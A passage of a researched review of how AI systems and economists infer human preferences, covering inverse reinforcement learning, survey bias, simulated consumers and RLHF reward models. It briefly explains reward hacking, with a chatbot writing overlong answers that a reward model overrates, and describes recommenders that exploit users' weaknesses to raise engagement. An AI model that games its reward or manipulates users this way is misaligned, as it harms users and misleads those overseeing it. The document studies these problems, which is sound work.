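Scientists often handle this sort of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and found that several absurd explanations are nearly as simple as any explanation can be. Fay might want nothing and have a planner that is just a list of what she does. She might want to do precisely what she does, and do it perfectly. Or she might hate everything she does and always do what she hates most. Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce her behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. Each of the absurd ones adds only a few lines to that description.

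We cannot use simplicity even to tell a sensible account of Fay's wants from its exact opposite. If we reverse both her wants and the way her planner responds to them, her behaviour stays the same and the program hardly gets longer.

The result depends on using a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which the right answer is very short. Armstrong and Mindermann also argued, without proving it, that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones because it has to specify the strength of every bias. But the problem of reversed wants does not depend on that argument. More data, stored or live, would not solve it, because the observer in the proof already knows everything the person would ever do. The observer needs assumptions about which wants are plausible and what counts as a mistake, as people make about each other all the time. Armstrong and Mindermann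 call these *normative assumptions*.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which reward functions remain possible under three standard models of behaviour, and exactly when a somewhat wrong model still leads to the right wants. Most work in the field assumes that people discount the future at a steady rate and are neutral about risk, but psychologists have found that both assumptions are often wrong. Skalse and Abate report that in experiments by Chan and colleagues, wrong models of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred wants, which shrank as the models improved. They also cite work by Freedman and colleagues showing that a mistake about which options a person had can be catastrophic, as it would be for Romeo's observer.

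### When the chooser is still learning

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) examines what an observer can infer about someone who is still learning what she likes. In one example, a viewer is discovering which films she likes, and the observer sees only what she watches. The researchers first assume only that her average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero. An observer who always guesses that her latest choice is her favourite then loses hardly more over time than she does. But no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of how much she values everything else. Once she has settled on thrillers, for example, her choices may not show whether she prefers comedy or horror as her second choice.

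The observer can do better if the viewer chooses by the Boltzmann formula and her estimates become accurate. She then keeps watching some films from genres she likes less, and the observer can infer how much she likes each genre from how often she watches it. A recommender may need to know only her favourite, but a planner allocating goods needs to know her second choice when the favourite is in short supply.

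Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, model a user who misperceives results. Suppose a headache remedy works 40% of the time, and Hana notices every success but mistakes half the failures for successes, so the remedy seems to her to work 70% of the time. If she starts with the same beliefs and learns in the same way as an unbiased user whose remedy really works 70% of the time, the two behave identically. An observer who sees only their choices, and does not know how well either remedy works, can do no better than guess which user is which, however long the record. Testing the remedies would provide a clue, just as a laboratory analysis of Fay's cereal bar would help to explain her purchases.

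Intervention can also reveal *confirmation bias*, the tendency to discount evidence that contradicts what one already believes. If the observer makes the chosen option fail several times in a row, an unbiased user gives up on it, while a biased user sticks with it. Biechy and colleagues proved that a finite run of failures can distinguish the two as reliably as the observer wants, provided the user trusted the option strongly at the start. Whether watching alone could detect this bias is an open question. The test misses people who overlook successes but never mistake a failure for a success, because they react to the forced failures just as an unbiased user would.

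This is a stronger argument for live evidence than the economists' complaint that data are always from the past, because it identifies something a learner can discover by intervening but may be unable to discover by watching. But the intervention is a planned series of failures, and the proof does not require a sale.

### A sale has the same gap

Tupy and Boettke argued that algorithms cannot elicit true valuations unless people's choices have consequences. Fay bears the consequences, since she pays $3 and eats the sugar, but her purchase does not settle whether she wants the bar. If most customers believe the wrapper, sales and prices will reflect demand that would collapse if those customers knew the truth. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a machine-learning system that shows people manipulative advertisements and concludes from their purchases that they really like the products.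 A shopkeeper who looked only at sales could make the same mistake.

A defender of markets can reply that disappointed customers stop buying and that rivals have a reason to expose a false label. That works well for a stale sandwich but less well when the harm takes years to appear, and information alone does not fix poor self-control. The defender might also ask who is entitled to say that Fay's evening resolution is more truly hers than her morning purchase. This is a fair question, but Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that it cannot be answered from her behaviour. The sale is therefore evidence of what she did, while what she wants remains in dispute.

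Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, built a model of this problem for online platforms. They compare a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it, although the guest may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away. Their user has a thoughtful self and an impulsive self, and they count only the thoughtful self's preferences as the user's own. After each post or video, the thoughtful self remains interested with probability *q*. With probability *p*, an item hooks the impulsive self, who moves on to the next one without considering whether to stop. While she is interested, each item is worth *v* on average, and the time it takes would be worth *W* elsewhere. If she visits at all, the expected results are:

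items viewed = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The second term in each formula comes from the time after she has lost interest but is still scrolling. With *v* = 2 and *W* = 1, the formulas give these figures:

| Content | *q* | *p* | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Harder to stop | 0.8 | 1/2 | 6 | 4 |
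| Much harder to stop | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The last two rows have the same average session length, but one user gains nothing and the other gains 10. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that if a platform can change only *p*, the setting with the longest sessions always leaves the user with no net benefit. If *p* rises any further, she stops visiting. They assumed the platform wants its users to be happy, so the failure comes from treating engagement as a measure of what people value. The model shows how this can happen, but not how often it does.

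Every item takes up the user's time, so a sacrifice alone does not make a choice informative. In the model, however, a charge for entry would help. The thoughtful self decides whether to visit and correctly foresees how the session will go, so she would pay up to 10 to enter for the content in the last row and nothing for the content in the row above. A charge for each item would be less informative, because the impulsive self might pay it. Markets can therefore produce better evidence than viewing records, depending on when people have to pay.

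### How to narrow the gap

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys methods that infer preferences, and sometimes beliefs, from a series of choices. Economists have long made their assumptions about behaviour explicit. In their models, they assume that people maximise expected rewards given their beliefs, and they attribute the remaining variation in choices to circumstances that the chooser sees and the researcher does not.

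Rawat and Rust describe a study of car taxes in Denmark, where the tax on new cars had long been high and had varied little. This creates the same difficulty as when coffee and tea have always cost the same. To get around it, Gillingham and colleagues used a model of how people own and trade cars to estimate preferences under the existing tax and then calculate what would happen under others. Their model predicts that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would make most Danes better off, raise more revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions. The model's assumptions substitute for the missing variation in prices, so the forecast is only as reliable as those assumptions.

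In a much larger example, from Google Maps, Rawat and Rust report that Barnes and colleagues used 110 million recorded trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and that the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%. Because the data were stored and choosing a route is not usually a purchase, this is good evidence that a learner can extract useful preferences from such records. However, a model that doesn't account for drivers' ignorance of some routes will mistake a driver who has never heard of a short cut for one who dislikes it.

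In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) propose a more general assumption, *resource rationality*. It treats many apparent errors as sensible uses of limited time and thinking power, and gives more weight to choices that people have thought about for longer. They suggest that this could rule out absurd explanations that favouring simple explanations cannot. Armstrong and Mindermann had already doubted a related idea, that biases are efficient responses to the conditions in which humans evolved. They thought it extremely difficult to apply, and objected that it roughly equates human goals with evolution's.

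Combining different kinds of evidence may better explain Fay's choice. Someone could tell her how much sugar the bar contains. If she had been misinformed, the most she would pay would fall from $5 to $1. If the explanation was poor self-control or liking, it would not change. She could also choose tomorrow's snack this evening. If poor self-control was the problem and choosing in the evening made her give later harm its full weight, she would pay no more than $2. If neither test changed the most she would pay, liking would be the best of the three explanations. Both tests need live choices and rely on assumptions, such as that she believes what she is told about the sugar.

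An easier method, which Kleinberg and colleagues suggest, is for platforms to ask users how long they wanted to stay and compare the answers with how long they stayed. In the third row of the table, the user wanted five items and viewed ten. Surveys produce far less data than viewing records, so they would use surveys mainly to find out where longer sessions are a good sign and where they are a bad one. But speech is also behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to it. Fay's statement that she regrets buying the bar is evidence only if we assume that people mostly mean what they say. That assumption is modest, though Armstrong and Mindermann note that even the order of the questions can change how people describe their values.

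Learning about people's errors also carries a risk, because a company that can separate Fay's wants from her weaknesses can use the knowledge to sell her more cereal bars. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, simulated a video recommender that had information on both what 150 users liked and which tricks worked on them. When it was set to get users to finish videos, they finished about 77% and were worse off than if they had done something else. When it was set to choose the videos they would like best, they finished only about 46% but were better off. The sizes of these gains and losses follow from numbers that Gorman and Armstrong chose.

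### Are preferences the right target?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also question whether an AI system should aim to satisfy preferences at all. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, such as health or honesty. A ranking of options omits those reasons, so it is a poor guide to what someone would want in a new situation.

Sometimes a person may have no complete ranking of the options. Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, uses the philosopher Ruth Chang's example of someone who has tasted apple pie and lemon sorbet and finds neither tastier. If she found them exactly equal, adding whipped cream to the pie should make it tastier to her than the sorbet, since she likes pie better with cream. Yet she may still find neither dessert tastier. Chang calls such options *on a par*. If she takes the pie, an observer who assumes a complete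 ranking will wrongly conclude that she finds it at least as tasty as the sorbet.

Another worry is that a system can satisfy people's preferences by changing them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that satisfying expressed preferences is an inadequate goal, because a system could meet it either by respecting people's choices or by shaping what they come to want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead hold each AI system to standards that suit its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected would negotiate and agree on.

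This objection is stronger against a general adviser than against a system that stocks shelves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that learning a reward function can suit narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against each other, and much grocery shopping is like that. Agreed standards also don't remove the need to find out what individuals want. A good shopping assistant would tell Fay about the sugar before ordering another bar, but it would still have to find out whether she minds.

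## Surveys, written text and simulated consumers as substitutes for purchases

Asking Fay whether she minds the sugar in her cereal bar is the easiest way to find out. But by the argument of Tupy and Boettke's op-ed in Human Progress, her answer would be worth little, because she loses nothing if it is wrong.

Economists have long tested whether surveys can substitute for purchases by comparing what people say they would pay with what they pay when the money is real. They call the difference *hypothetical bias* and often express it as a ratio. If people say they would pay an average of $12 for a lamp but actually pay an average of $10, the ratio is 1.2.

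### How much people overstate

*Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) combined 77 studies that had measured both stated and actual willingness to pay for the same product or service. Across 115 comparisons, people overstated what they would pay by an average of 21%, although they understated it in 16. The average excludes two extreme results, in which the stated and actual figures differed by a factor of eight or nine.

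Other researchers have found a larger bias. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* analysed 462 observations from 87 studies and found that people overstate what they would pay by a factor of two. Other pooled estimates range from a median of 1.35 across 83 comparisons to a mean of 3.2 across 159. Some of this spread arises because a few very large ratios can raise a mean a lot but barely change a median. The goods also differ, and Schmidt and Bijmolt point out that the earlier meta-analyses by List and Gallet (2001) and by Murphy and colleagues (2005) concentrated on public goods. Most people have far less experience putting a dollar value on a cleaner river than on shampoo.

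These results count against the strict revelation claim, that only costly choices show what a person wants. A firm can still learn from a survey whose answers run a fifth too high that people value one product at about $10 and another at about $50. But the results support the milder claim that costly choices show more, because without some paid choices for comparison, nobody would know how much to subtract from the survey answers.

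They are also results about averages. Suppose one person would pay $5 but answers $18, and another would pay $15 but answers $6. The ratio of the averages is still 1.2, although the survey ranks the two people in the wrong order.

### Whether researchers can correct the bias

Penn and Hu (2018), in *Understanding Hypothetical Bias*, analysed 131 studies to find out where the bias comes from and how to reduce it. They found that four techniques help. Researchers can warn respondents beforehand that people tend to exaggerate, a warning economists call *cheap talk*. They can persuade respondents that the survey may affect later decisions, such as whether a park gets built. They can ask respondents how sure they are and count an unsure yes as a no, or ask them to choose between options with stated prices instead of naming a sum.

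Penn and Hu (2019) report in *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias* that warning respondents about hypothetical bias works better where the bias is large to begin with. Penn and Hu (2023) found in *Adjusting and Calibrating Elicited Values Based on Follow-up Certainty Questions* that asking respondents how certain they are of their answers can eliminate the bias or even overcorrect it.

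The evidence on choice questions conflicts. Schmidt and Bijmolt found that valuations inferred from choices among products overstated real payments by about 10 percentage points more than answers to direct questions did. One explanation they offer is that people answer the first question more or less at random and then stay consistent with that answer. Their data covered only private goods, while Penn and Hu also covered public ones, so both findings may be right.

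The size of the bias also depends on the product and on who answers. Schmidt and Bijmolt's statistical model predicts these overstatements:

| | Direct question | Inferred from choices |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday goods | 9% | 19% |
| Specialty goods, which take a lot of searching to buy | 28% | 40% |
| Everyday goods, students only | −2% | 7% |

Dividing every answer by the same ratio is risky because the bias differs between products. If it were the same everywhere, the ranking of products would be right even before the correction. Suppose people say they would pay $110 for a specialist camera lens and $100 for a year's supply of coffee. Dividing both answers by the average ratio of 1.21 gives $91 for the lens and $83 for the coffee. Using the table's separate figures for direct questions gives $86 for the lens and $92 for the coffee, which reverses the order. So a correction works only if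 somebody has already used real money to measure the bias for similar goods, questions and people.

### Surveys in which an answer can cost money

Researchers can make answers binding instead of correcting hypothetical ones. Schmidt and Bijmolt describe a lottery that Becker, DeGroot and Marschak devised in 1964. Suppose Ivan values a lamp at $20. He names the most he would pay, and the experimenter then draws a price at random. If the price is no higher than the figure he named, he must buy the lamp at that price. Otherwise he cannot buy it.

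If Ivan exaggerates and says $30, he may have to pay $26 for a lamp worth $20 to him. If he says $12, he may miss the chance to buy it for $15. His answer decides whether he buys but has no effect on the price, so he does best by telling the truth.

Ding and colleagues applied the same principle to choice surveys in 2005. A participant chooses among several products a number of times, and the researcher then picks one of those choices at random and carries it out. Because any choice might be picked, a single real purchase gives the participant a reason to answer every question honestly. Economists call such surveys *incentive-aligned*. In a 2007 version, Ding used the choices to work out what the participant would pay for one particular product and entered that figure in the lottery.

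These methods attach consequences to people's answers, as Tupy and Boettke demand, but a random draw sets the price instead of competition among sellers. Outside markets still affect the answers, because Ivan has no reason to offer $20 for a lamp that a nearby shop sells for $15. The researcher also needs a finished product to hand over, so firms still rely on hypothetical questions to forecast demand for products that do not exist yet.

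### Simulated purchase intent

Language models learn from huge amounts of text in which people describe what they like, regret and complain about. Companies now sell access to simulated consumers built on these models, which could replace survey respondents as well as purchase data. A simulation may not match what people say, and even if it does, it may not match what they do, because people don't always act as they say they will.

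Most tests of simulated consumers check only whether they match survey answers. Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues (2026), in *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research*, argue that such a match cannot show that a simulation predicts costly behaviour, such as buying a heat pump. They also warn that simulated people may be too consistent. In one study they cite, people's belief in a story was only moderately related to whether they shared it, but in the simulation the two were almost perfectly correlated. Some of them work for Artificial Societies, a company in the field, so their criticism goes against their commercial interest.

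The best-known success concerns average purchase intent. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025) used 57 surveys in which a total of 9,300 Americans had rated ideas for personal-care products from 1 (would definitely not buy) to 5 (definitely would). When the researchers asked GPT-4o to play a consumer and give a number, it nearly always chose 3, while most people chose 4 or 5. They then let it answer in its own words and measured how close each reply was in meaning to five reference statements, one for each rating. This produced a much more realistic spread of ratings.

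To set a ceiling for judging the simulated averages, Maier and colleagues repeatedly split the people in each survey into two halves and measured how well the ratings from one half matched those from the other. The correlation between simulated and real averages reached about 90% of that ceiling, compared with 65% for a conventional machine-learning program trained on half of the surveys. Without details such as the age and income of the person being simulated, the score for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 92% to 50%.

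The benchmark was what people said they would buy, so a simulation that matched it perfectly would also copy any hypothetical bias in those answers. Two of the nine researchers worked for Colgate-Palmolive, which would benefit from cheaper surveys. The result applies to averages over whole panels, and Tigre and Souto (2026) note in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* that the simulation did not consistently reproduce differences by gender, region or ethnicity.

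### Digital twins

A *digital twin* is a language model that answers as a particular person, using information about that person. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) built twins of more than 2,000 Americans from their answers to over 500 questions. On questions held back for testing, the twins were 71.7% accurate, or about 88% as accurate as people were at reproducing their own answers when asked again later.

Accuracy here means closeness on the answer scale. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin is off by one step out of a possible six, so its accuracy is 0.833. A twin can score well on this measure without using any information about the person. Suppose three people answer 3, 4 and 5. A program that always answers 4 has an average accuracy of 0.889, even though its answers don't distinguish between them.

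Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, therefore compared the twins with simpler alternatives. They invited people from the same group to take part in 19 new studies, with 164 outcomes ranging from views on hiring algorithms to willingness to share misinformation. They also calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins', to see whether people who scored high on a question had twins who scored high too.

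| What the researchers gave the model | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No model: random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The 500 answers did not significantly improve accuracy over the 14 demographic facts. They improved the correlation, but it remained weak. The twins' mean answer was also a poor estimate, differing from the human mean by 0.35 standard deviations. Peng and colleagues calculate that surveying about ten people would give a similar error.

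In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) had more success with data collected for other purposes. They built twins of 500 Germans from a long-running household survey and tested them on 183 other questions. The best accuracy was 78.8% and the best correlation was 0.59. Twins improved as the model received more of a person's past answers, though the gains shrank. The correlation is three times as high as in Peng and colleagues' test, probably because the test questions came from the same survey as the answers used to build the twins. Someone's answer about job satisfaction predicts their answer about income satisfaction well, but predicts their views on hiring algorithms much less well.

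Later work gives similar reasons for caution. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) argues that accuracy in predicting individuals is impossible to interpret unless it is compared with predictions from demographics alone. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested models on personality questionnaires and found that many gave answers close to the population average or to their own defaults, even when their average error was low. In *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), a statistical model fitted to other people's real answers did as well as the best of 47 language models.

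Choices about money are harder still to predict. *Pay What LLM Wants* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2025) used answers from 522 Koreans in their thirties, who said whether they would attend an art exhibition and a concert and how much they would pay if they could name their own price. Three language models tried to predict these answers from 65 items of information about each person, including income, education and cultural tastes. None got all the answers right for even 5% of the participants. This is a strict test, because it requires the exact sum.

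The models did better on general tendencies. Choi and colleagues checked whether traits such as education shifted simulated and real answers in the same direction, and 55–66% of them did. The figure rose to 72–86% when the models were given each person's real answers to earlier questions in the same survey. Again, the people were answering hypothetically, so the study cannot show how well the models predict what people actually pay.

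### Simulated responses to prices

A firm setting a price, or a planner deciding how to share out scarce goods, needs to know how demand changes with price. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, studied this for 40 supermarket products at 11 prices, from zero to twice the normal price. They asked about 1,000 Americans whether they would buy each product at a randomly chosen price, and fewer people said yes as the price rose. But simulated shoppers based on GPT-4o mini at first became more likely to buy as the price rose from zero, then less likely as it rose further.

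The model had used the price to infer details the question left out. When Gui and Toubia raised a product's price, the model also gave higher estimates of the competing product's price and of what the customer had paid last time. These guesses are reasonable in ordinary life, where a $4 cola usually means an expensive shop or a general rise in prices, but they are wrong in an experiment that changes only one price.

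Adding more detail helped only up to a point. When the researchers specified the competing product's price, simulated shoppers bought Coca-Cola if it cost no more than the competitor and refused it otherwise. Real shoppers rarely follow a single price comparison so strictly.

A better solution was to tell the model that the researchers had set the price at random. This reduced GPT-4o mini's average error in the share of people buying from 53 to 40 percentage points, which is still far too large to be useful. Training the model further on real survey answers helped much more. When Gui and Toubia tested it on types of product left out of this training, the error fell to 13 points, or 11 if they also explained the random pricing in both the training and the test.

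They then added Amazon purchase records to the training data. The records didn't include decisions against buying. The error rose from 13 to 23 points without an explanation of how the prices had arisen, but was 12 with one. Purchase records therefore don't automatically improve a forecast, even though every purchase had consequences for the buyer, because the learner also has to know how the prices came about.

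Better reasoning alone does not solve the problem for more capable models. *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation* (2026) repeated the test with five models, including GPT-5. None reproduced the human result when given the basic question, but all did after the experiment was explained. Gui and Toubia argue that this will remain true of future models, because the correct answer to "would you buy this at $4?" depends on whether someone has changed the price or the shopper has merely come across it.

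Language models may misjudge how much consumers would pay for a feature even when they correctly predict the direction of a preference. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, inferred models' willingness to pay from their choices between travel options. The values were generally higher than human benchmarks and changed with the wording of the instructions. Tigre and Souto report that in a study by Brand and colleagues, GPT-3.5 valued a laptop's built-in projector at about three times the human figure, although the newer GPT-4o came close to it.

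### A test against receipts

In September 2026, Kutzner and colleagues wrote that, as far as they knew, researchers had compared simulated consumers with real behaviour only in laboratory tasks and economic games. A month later, *TwinStore* (Lee, 2026) tested simulated consumers against supermarket receipts. Lee's software shows a language model pictures of shelves with products and price tags, and the model selects what would catch a shopper's eye. Lee used 39 weeks of purchases by American households to simulate what they would buy in the next 14 weeks, and tested the result on 150 households not used to adjust the software.

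The simulated mix of products was close to the real one. On a measure where zero means identical, the difference was 0.017–0.018, compared with 0.012 between the households' own earlier and later purchases. Each household's simulated trip predicted its purchases only slightly better than a list of the store's best-sellers did, with a hit rate about three percentage points higher.

Simulated shoppers also responded to prices within the range that earlier field studies found. That range is wide, with a 10% price rise cutting sales by between 7% and 26%. The comparison figures came from other retailers, so this part of the test does not show that the same households would have reacted the same way.

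This is better evidence than agreement with a survey, because the households had spent their own money. But most of the information given to the model also came from purchases, so the test mainly shows what a learner can do with receipts, rather than whether it needs them. When Lee hid the purchase history and told the models only about the household, the simulation still captured some differences between demographic groups. The correlation with the real differences was 0.27, compared with 0.30 for one earlier receipt from the household.

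Lee was evaluating his own software, and the receipts have been public since 2017, so they may have been in the language models' training data. A cleaner test would use purchases made after a model's training data ended, but none of the studies described here did that. Peng and colleagues came closer than most by running new studies with new material, but they measured survey answers and other responses instead of purchases. Simulations seem to be less accurate on new questions. Tigre and Souto cite a study by Morris and colleagues in which a simulation came within about 4 percentage points of the real result on a political question that pollsters often ask, but missed by 10 to 18 points on new questions about immigration.

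### What real answers are still needed for

Tigre and Souto separate two causes of error in a simulated panel. The panel may contain the wrong mix of people, such as too many young city-dwellers, or the model may generate inaccurate answers for its members. Giving the young city-dwellers less weight corrects the mix. But if the model exaggerates how much they would like a product, the researcher needs real answers from similar people to correct the exaggeration, because reweighting doesn't change the simulated answers.

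Correcting an average can also make estimates worse for particular groups. Tigre and Souto describe work by Krsteski and colleagues in which a correction for the whole population increased the error for women by 58.5%. A company selling one shampoo to everyone might accept that, but someone allocating medical care should not.

Combining simulated and real answers looks more promising than simulation alone. According to Kinzinger and Hartmann, Wang and colleagues did this in two choice surveys and needed 25–80% less human data. The real answers could come from surveys with binding choices, so that decisions with real consequences would correct simulations based on text that committed its writers to nothing.

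### When there is no price to observe

Some of the things people care about most, such as friendships and extra years of life, have no usable price. Economists often estimate the value of a longer life from the higher pay in dangerous jobs, but *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is weak evidence. Dangerous jobs differ from safe ones in other ways, the people who take them are not typical, and most people are bad at judging small changes in risk. Someone who forgets to wear a seat belt may still value staying alive above almost everything else. In such cases, the answer to a hypothetical question may reveal more about people's preferences than a choice with real consequences.

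Abdel Haq and colleagues used 28 short life stories about work, family, friendships and death. They varied details such as income, age at death and hardship at work, and asked Americans which of two lives they would prefer for themselves. Their main analysis covers 29,748 choices by 2,907 people. They then gave the same pairs of stories to GPT-5.4. The human results were unpublished at the time, so the model could not have copied them, although people had made the choices about a year before this version appeared.

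The researchers calculated how much income each story was worth, on average, to people and to GPT-5.4, and the two sets of values matched closely when the model answered without reasoning first. Their estimates imply that, relative to income, the model valued a longer life about 45% more than people did and gave hardship at work about 31% less weight. Neither difference was statistically significant, because the human figures were so uncertain. When the model reasoned before answering, it predicted people's choices better but valued a longer life at more than twice the human figure.

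When GPT-5.4 answered directly, the order of the stories also affected its choices in a way that no human preference explains. The effect was about five times as strong as in people, and in the opposite direction. Randomising the order stops this from distorting the averages, but a single answer from the model could still depend on which story came first.

Two people who read the same pair of stories chose the same life about 61% of the time. The model agreed with a given person roughly 66% of the time, or 68% if it reasoned first, so it was a better guide to someone's choice than another person was. This does not mean that it had learned that individual's preferences. When people saw the same pair again four weeks later, they repeated their own choice only 74% of the time. The model was more consistent, and the researchers estimate that it picked the life most people preferred in 86–92%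 of cases. On average, though, about a fifth of people truly preferred the other life.

Participants did not have to live the lives they chose, so the experiment cannot show whether they were exaggerating. Ding made product choices binding, but neither a researcher nor a market could do that for these choices. The human answers are the best available benchmark here, but they have not been checked against paid choices, as answers about a lamp can be.

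Pirrong gave the way he weighs leisure against the things money buys as an example of something an AI could not learn. Abdel Haq and colleagues studied similar trade-offs, and their results suggest that a model can estimate them roughly for Americans in general. But the model's estimates hardly improved when they gave it each respondent's age, sex, family situation and answers to eight questions about matters such as work, money and risk.

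## How AI systems learn preferences from comparisons and live feedback

Abdel Haq and colleagues asked people which of two lives they would rather have. AI developers similarly show people two answers to the same request, record which one they prefer, and use thousands of these comparisons to train a chatbot. This method is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF.

Developers usually turn the comparisons into scores with the Bradley-Terry model. According to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023), Zermelo first described the model in 1928, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Chess players' Elo ratings come from a closely related method.

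### From choices to scores

The model gives each option a score, *r*, and assumes that the chance of someone choosing *a* over *b* depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(*a* over *b*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*))))

If the scores are equal, the chance of choosing *a* over *b* is 50%. If people choose *a* three times as often as *b*, the chance is 75%, and *a*'s score must be higher by ln 3, or about 1.10. The predictions depend only on the gaps between scores, so adding 10 to every score would change none of them. With two options, this is the same formula that described Gus's choices between tea and coffee, so a gap again combines how much people care with how reliably they choose.

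The formula also predicts the results of comparisons nobody has made. If *a* beats *b* by 3 to 1 and *b* beats *c* by 3 to 1, the score gaps add up to 2.20, so *a* should beat *c* by 9 to 1. The formula assumes people's preferences add up this way, and that assumption can be wrong. If most people chose *c* over *a*, no set of scores could fit all three results.

A *reward model* extends the method to text that nobody has compared. Developers take a language model and replace the part that predicts the next word with one that produces a single number. They then adjust the model, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes, to give higher probabilities to the choices people made. In the example, the log-probabilities of three choices of *a* and one of *b* add up to 3 ln P + ln(1 − P), where P is the probability of choosing *a*. This total is highest when P is 3/4, the share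 of choices that went to *a*. Because the score depends on an answer's wording, training on a choice between two answers also changes the scores of similar answers.

A gap of 1.10 might come from one person who picks *a* three times out of four, or from three people who always prefer *a* and a fourth who always prefers *b*. In the second case, the reward model ranks the two answers wrongly for the fourth person, and more comparisons from the same four people would only reduce the uncertainty in that ranking.

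### When a score has a money value

To express a score in dollars, the learner needs choices between options with different prices. Suppose each extra dollar on the price of an option lowers its score by 0.55. A gap of 1.10 is then worth about $2, because *a* would lose its whole advantage if it cost $2 more than *b*. In general, willingness to pay for a feature is the feature's effect on the score divided by the effect of a dollar of price, with the sign reversed. NYU Stern's *Discrete Choice Modeling* explains the division by treating the effect of cost as a stand-in for the value of extra income. As with Gus's tea, carelessness doesn't change the answer, because it shrinks both effects in proportion. If both halved, the gap would still be worth $2.

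*What is in a Price?* (Pillai and Chandrawat, 2025) tested the calculation on 300 simulated shoppers, each of whom made 20 choices between two iPhones with different features and prices. The researchers gave the shoppers known valuations, which varied from person to person, and tried to recover the averages from the choices alone. They estimated $199 for a better camera, whose true average was $200, and $102 for extra storage, whose true average was $100. The simulated shoppers chose by the same formula that the researchers used to interpret the choices, so the test confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show that real shoppers behave this way.

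If every option costs the same, price cancels out when the options' scores are compared, and the data fit equally well whether a score difference of 1.10 is worth ten cents or a thousand dollars. The software described in *Efficient and Accessible Discrete Choice Experiments* (2025) therefore calculates willingness to pay only when the experiment included a price or another cost. People who compare two chatbot answers usually pay nothing for either, so collecting more of these comparisons would not give the scores a money value. A developer could vary how long each answer took to arrive and express score differences in minutes of waiting, but that also requires asking people to give something up.

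### Why a fixed set of comparisons fails on new options

After fitting a reward model, developers train the chatbot to write answers that score highly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that as this training gets stronger, the chatbot may produce more answers unlike any that people judged. The reward model still scores these answers, but no human choices support the scores. Researchers use the term *reward hacking* for cases where the chatbot finds answers that score well but do not do what people wanted.

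Answer length is a common example. Suppose people compared answers of 50 to 300 words and, for every extra 100 words, preferred the longer answer by 3 to 1, because it usually contained more of what they needed. The reward model's score then rises by 1.10 per 100 words. If the model extends this pattern, it scores a 3,000-word answer about 30 points above a 300-word one, and so predicts that people are practically certain to prefer the longer answer. Most readers would probably hate an answer that long, but the data include no comparisons that would show this.

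Asking a few people to compare the 3,000-word answer with the 300-word one would expose the mistake. Testing the reward model on comparisons held back from the same set would not, because those answers are all short too. When Dana's receipts could not determine a single answer, they gave a range of possible purchases, which showed the limits of the data. An ordinary reward model doesn't show those limits, because it gives one number for every answer, including those far from anything in its data.

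*The Importance of Online Data* (2024) expresses the problem as the ratio of the chance that the trained chatbot writes an answer to the chance that the answer appears in the stored data. If the chatbot writes an answer one time in ten and the data would contain it one time in a million, the ratio is 100,000. The paper proves that some popular methods of training on fixed comparisons need this ratio to stay below a limit for every answer a chatbot might write. Methods that keep generating new answers during training need the ratio to stay below a limit only for chatbots that remain close to the starting one.

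### Experiments with fixed and new comparisons

Researchers call training *offline* when it uses a fixed set of answers and *online* when the chatbot keeps writing new ones for comparison. In much online training, a reward model fitted to earlier human choices, not a person, judges the new answers, so the training adds no new evidence about what people want.

Even so, it can help a great deal. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained a small Llama model on requests from real ChatGPT users. A reward model picked the best and worst of several answers to each request, and training made the model more likely to write answers like the best one. The researchers varied only how often the model wrote a new batch of answers. GPT-4 then compared the results with a standard set of answers, which gave these win rates:

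| Training | When the model wrote the answers | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.3% |
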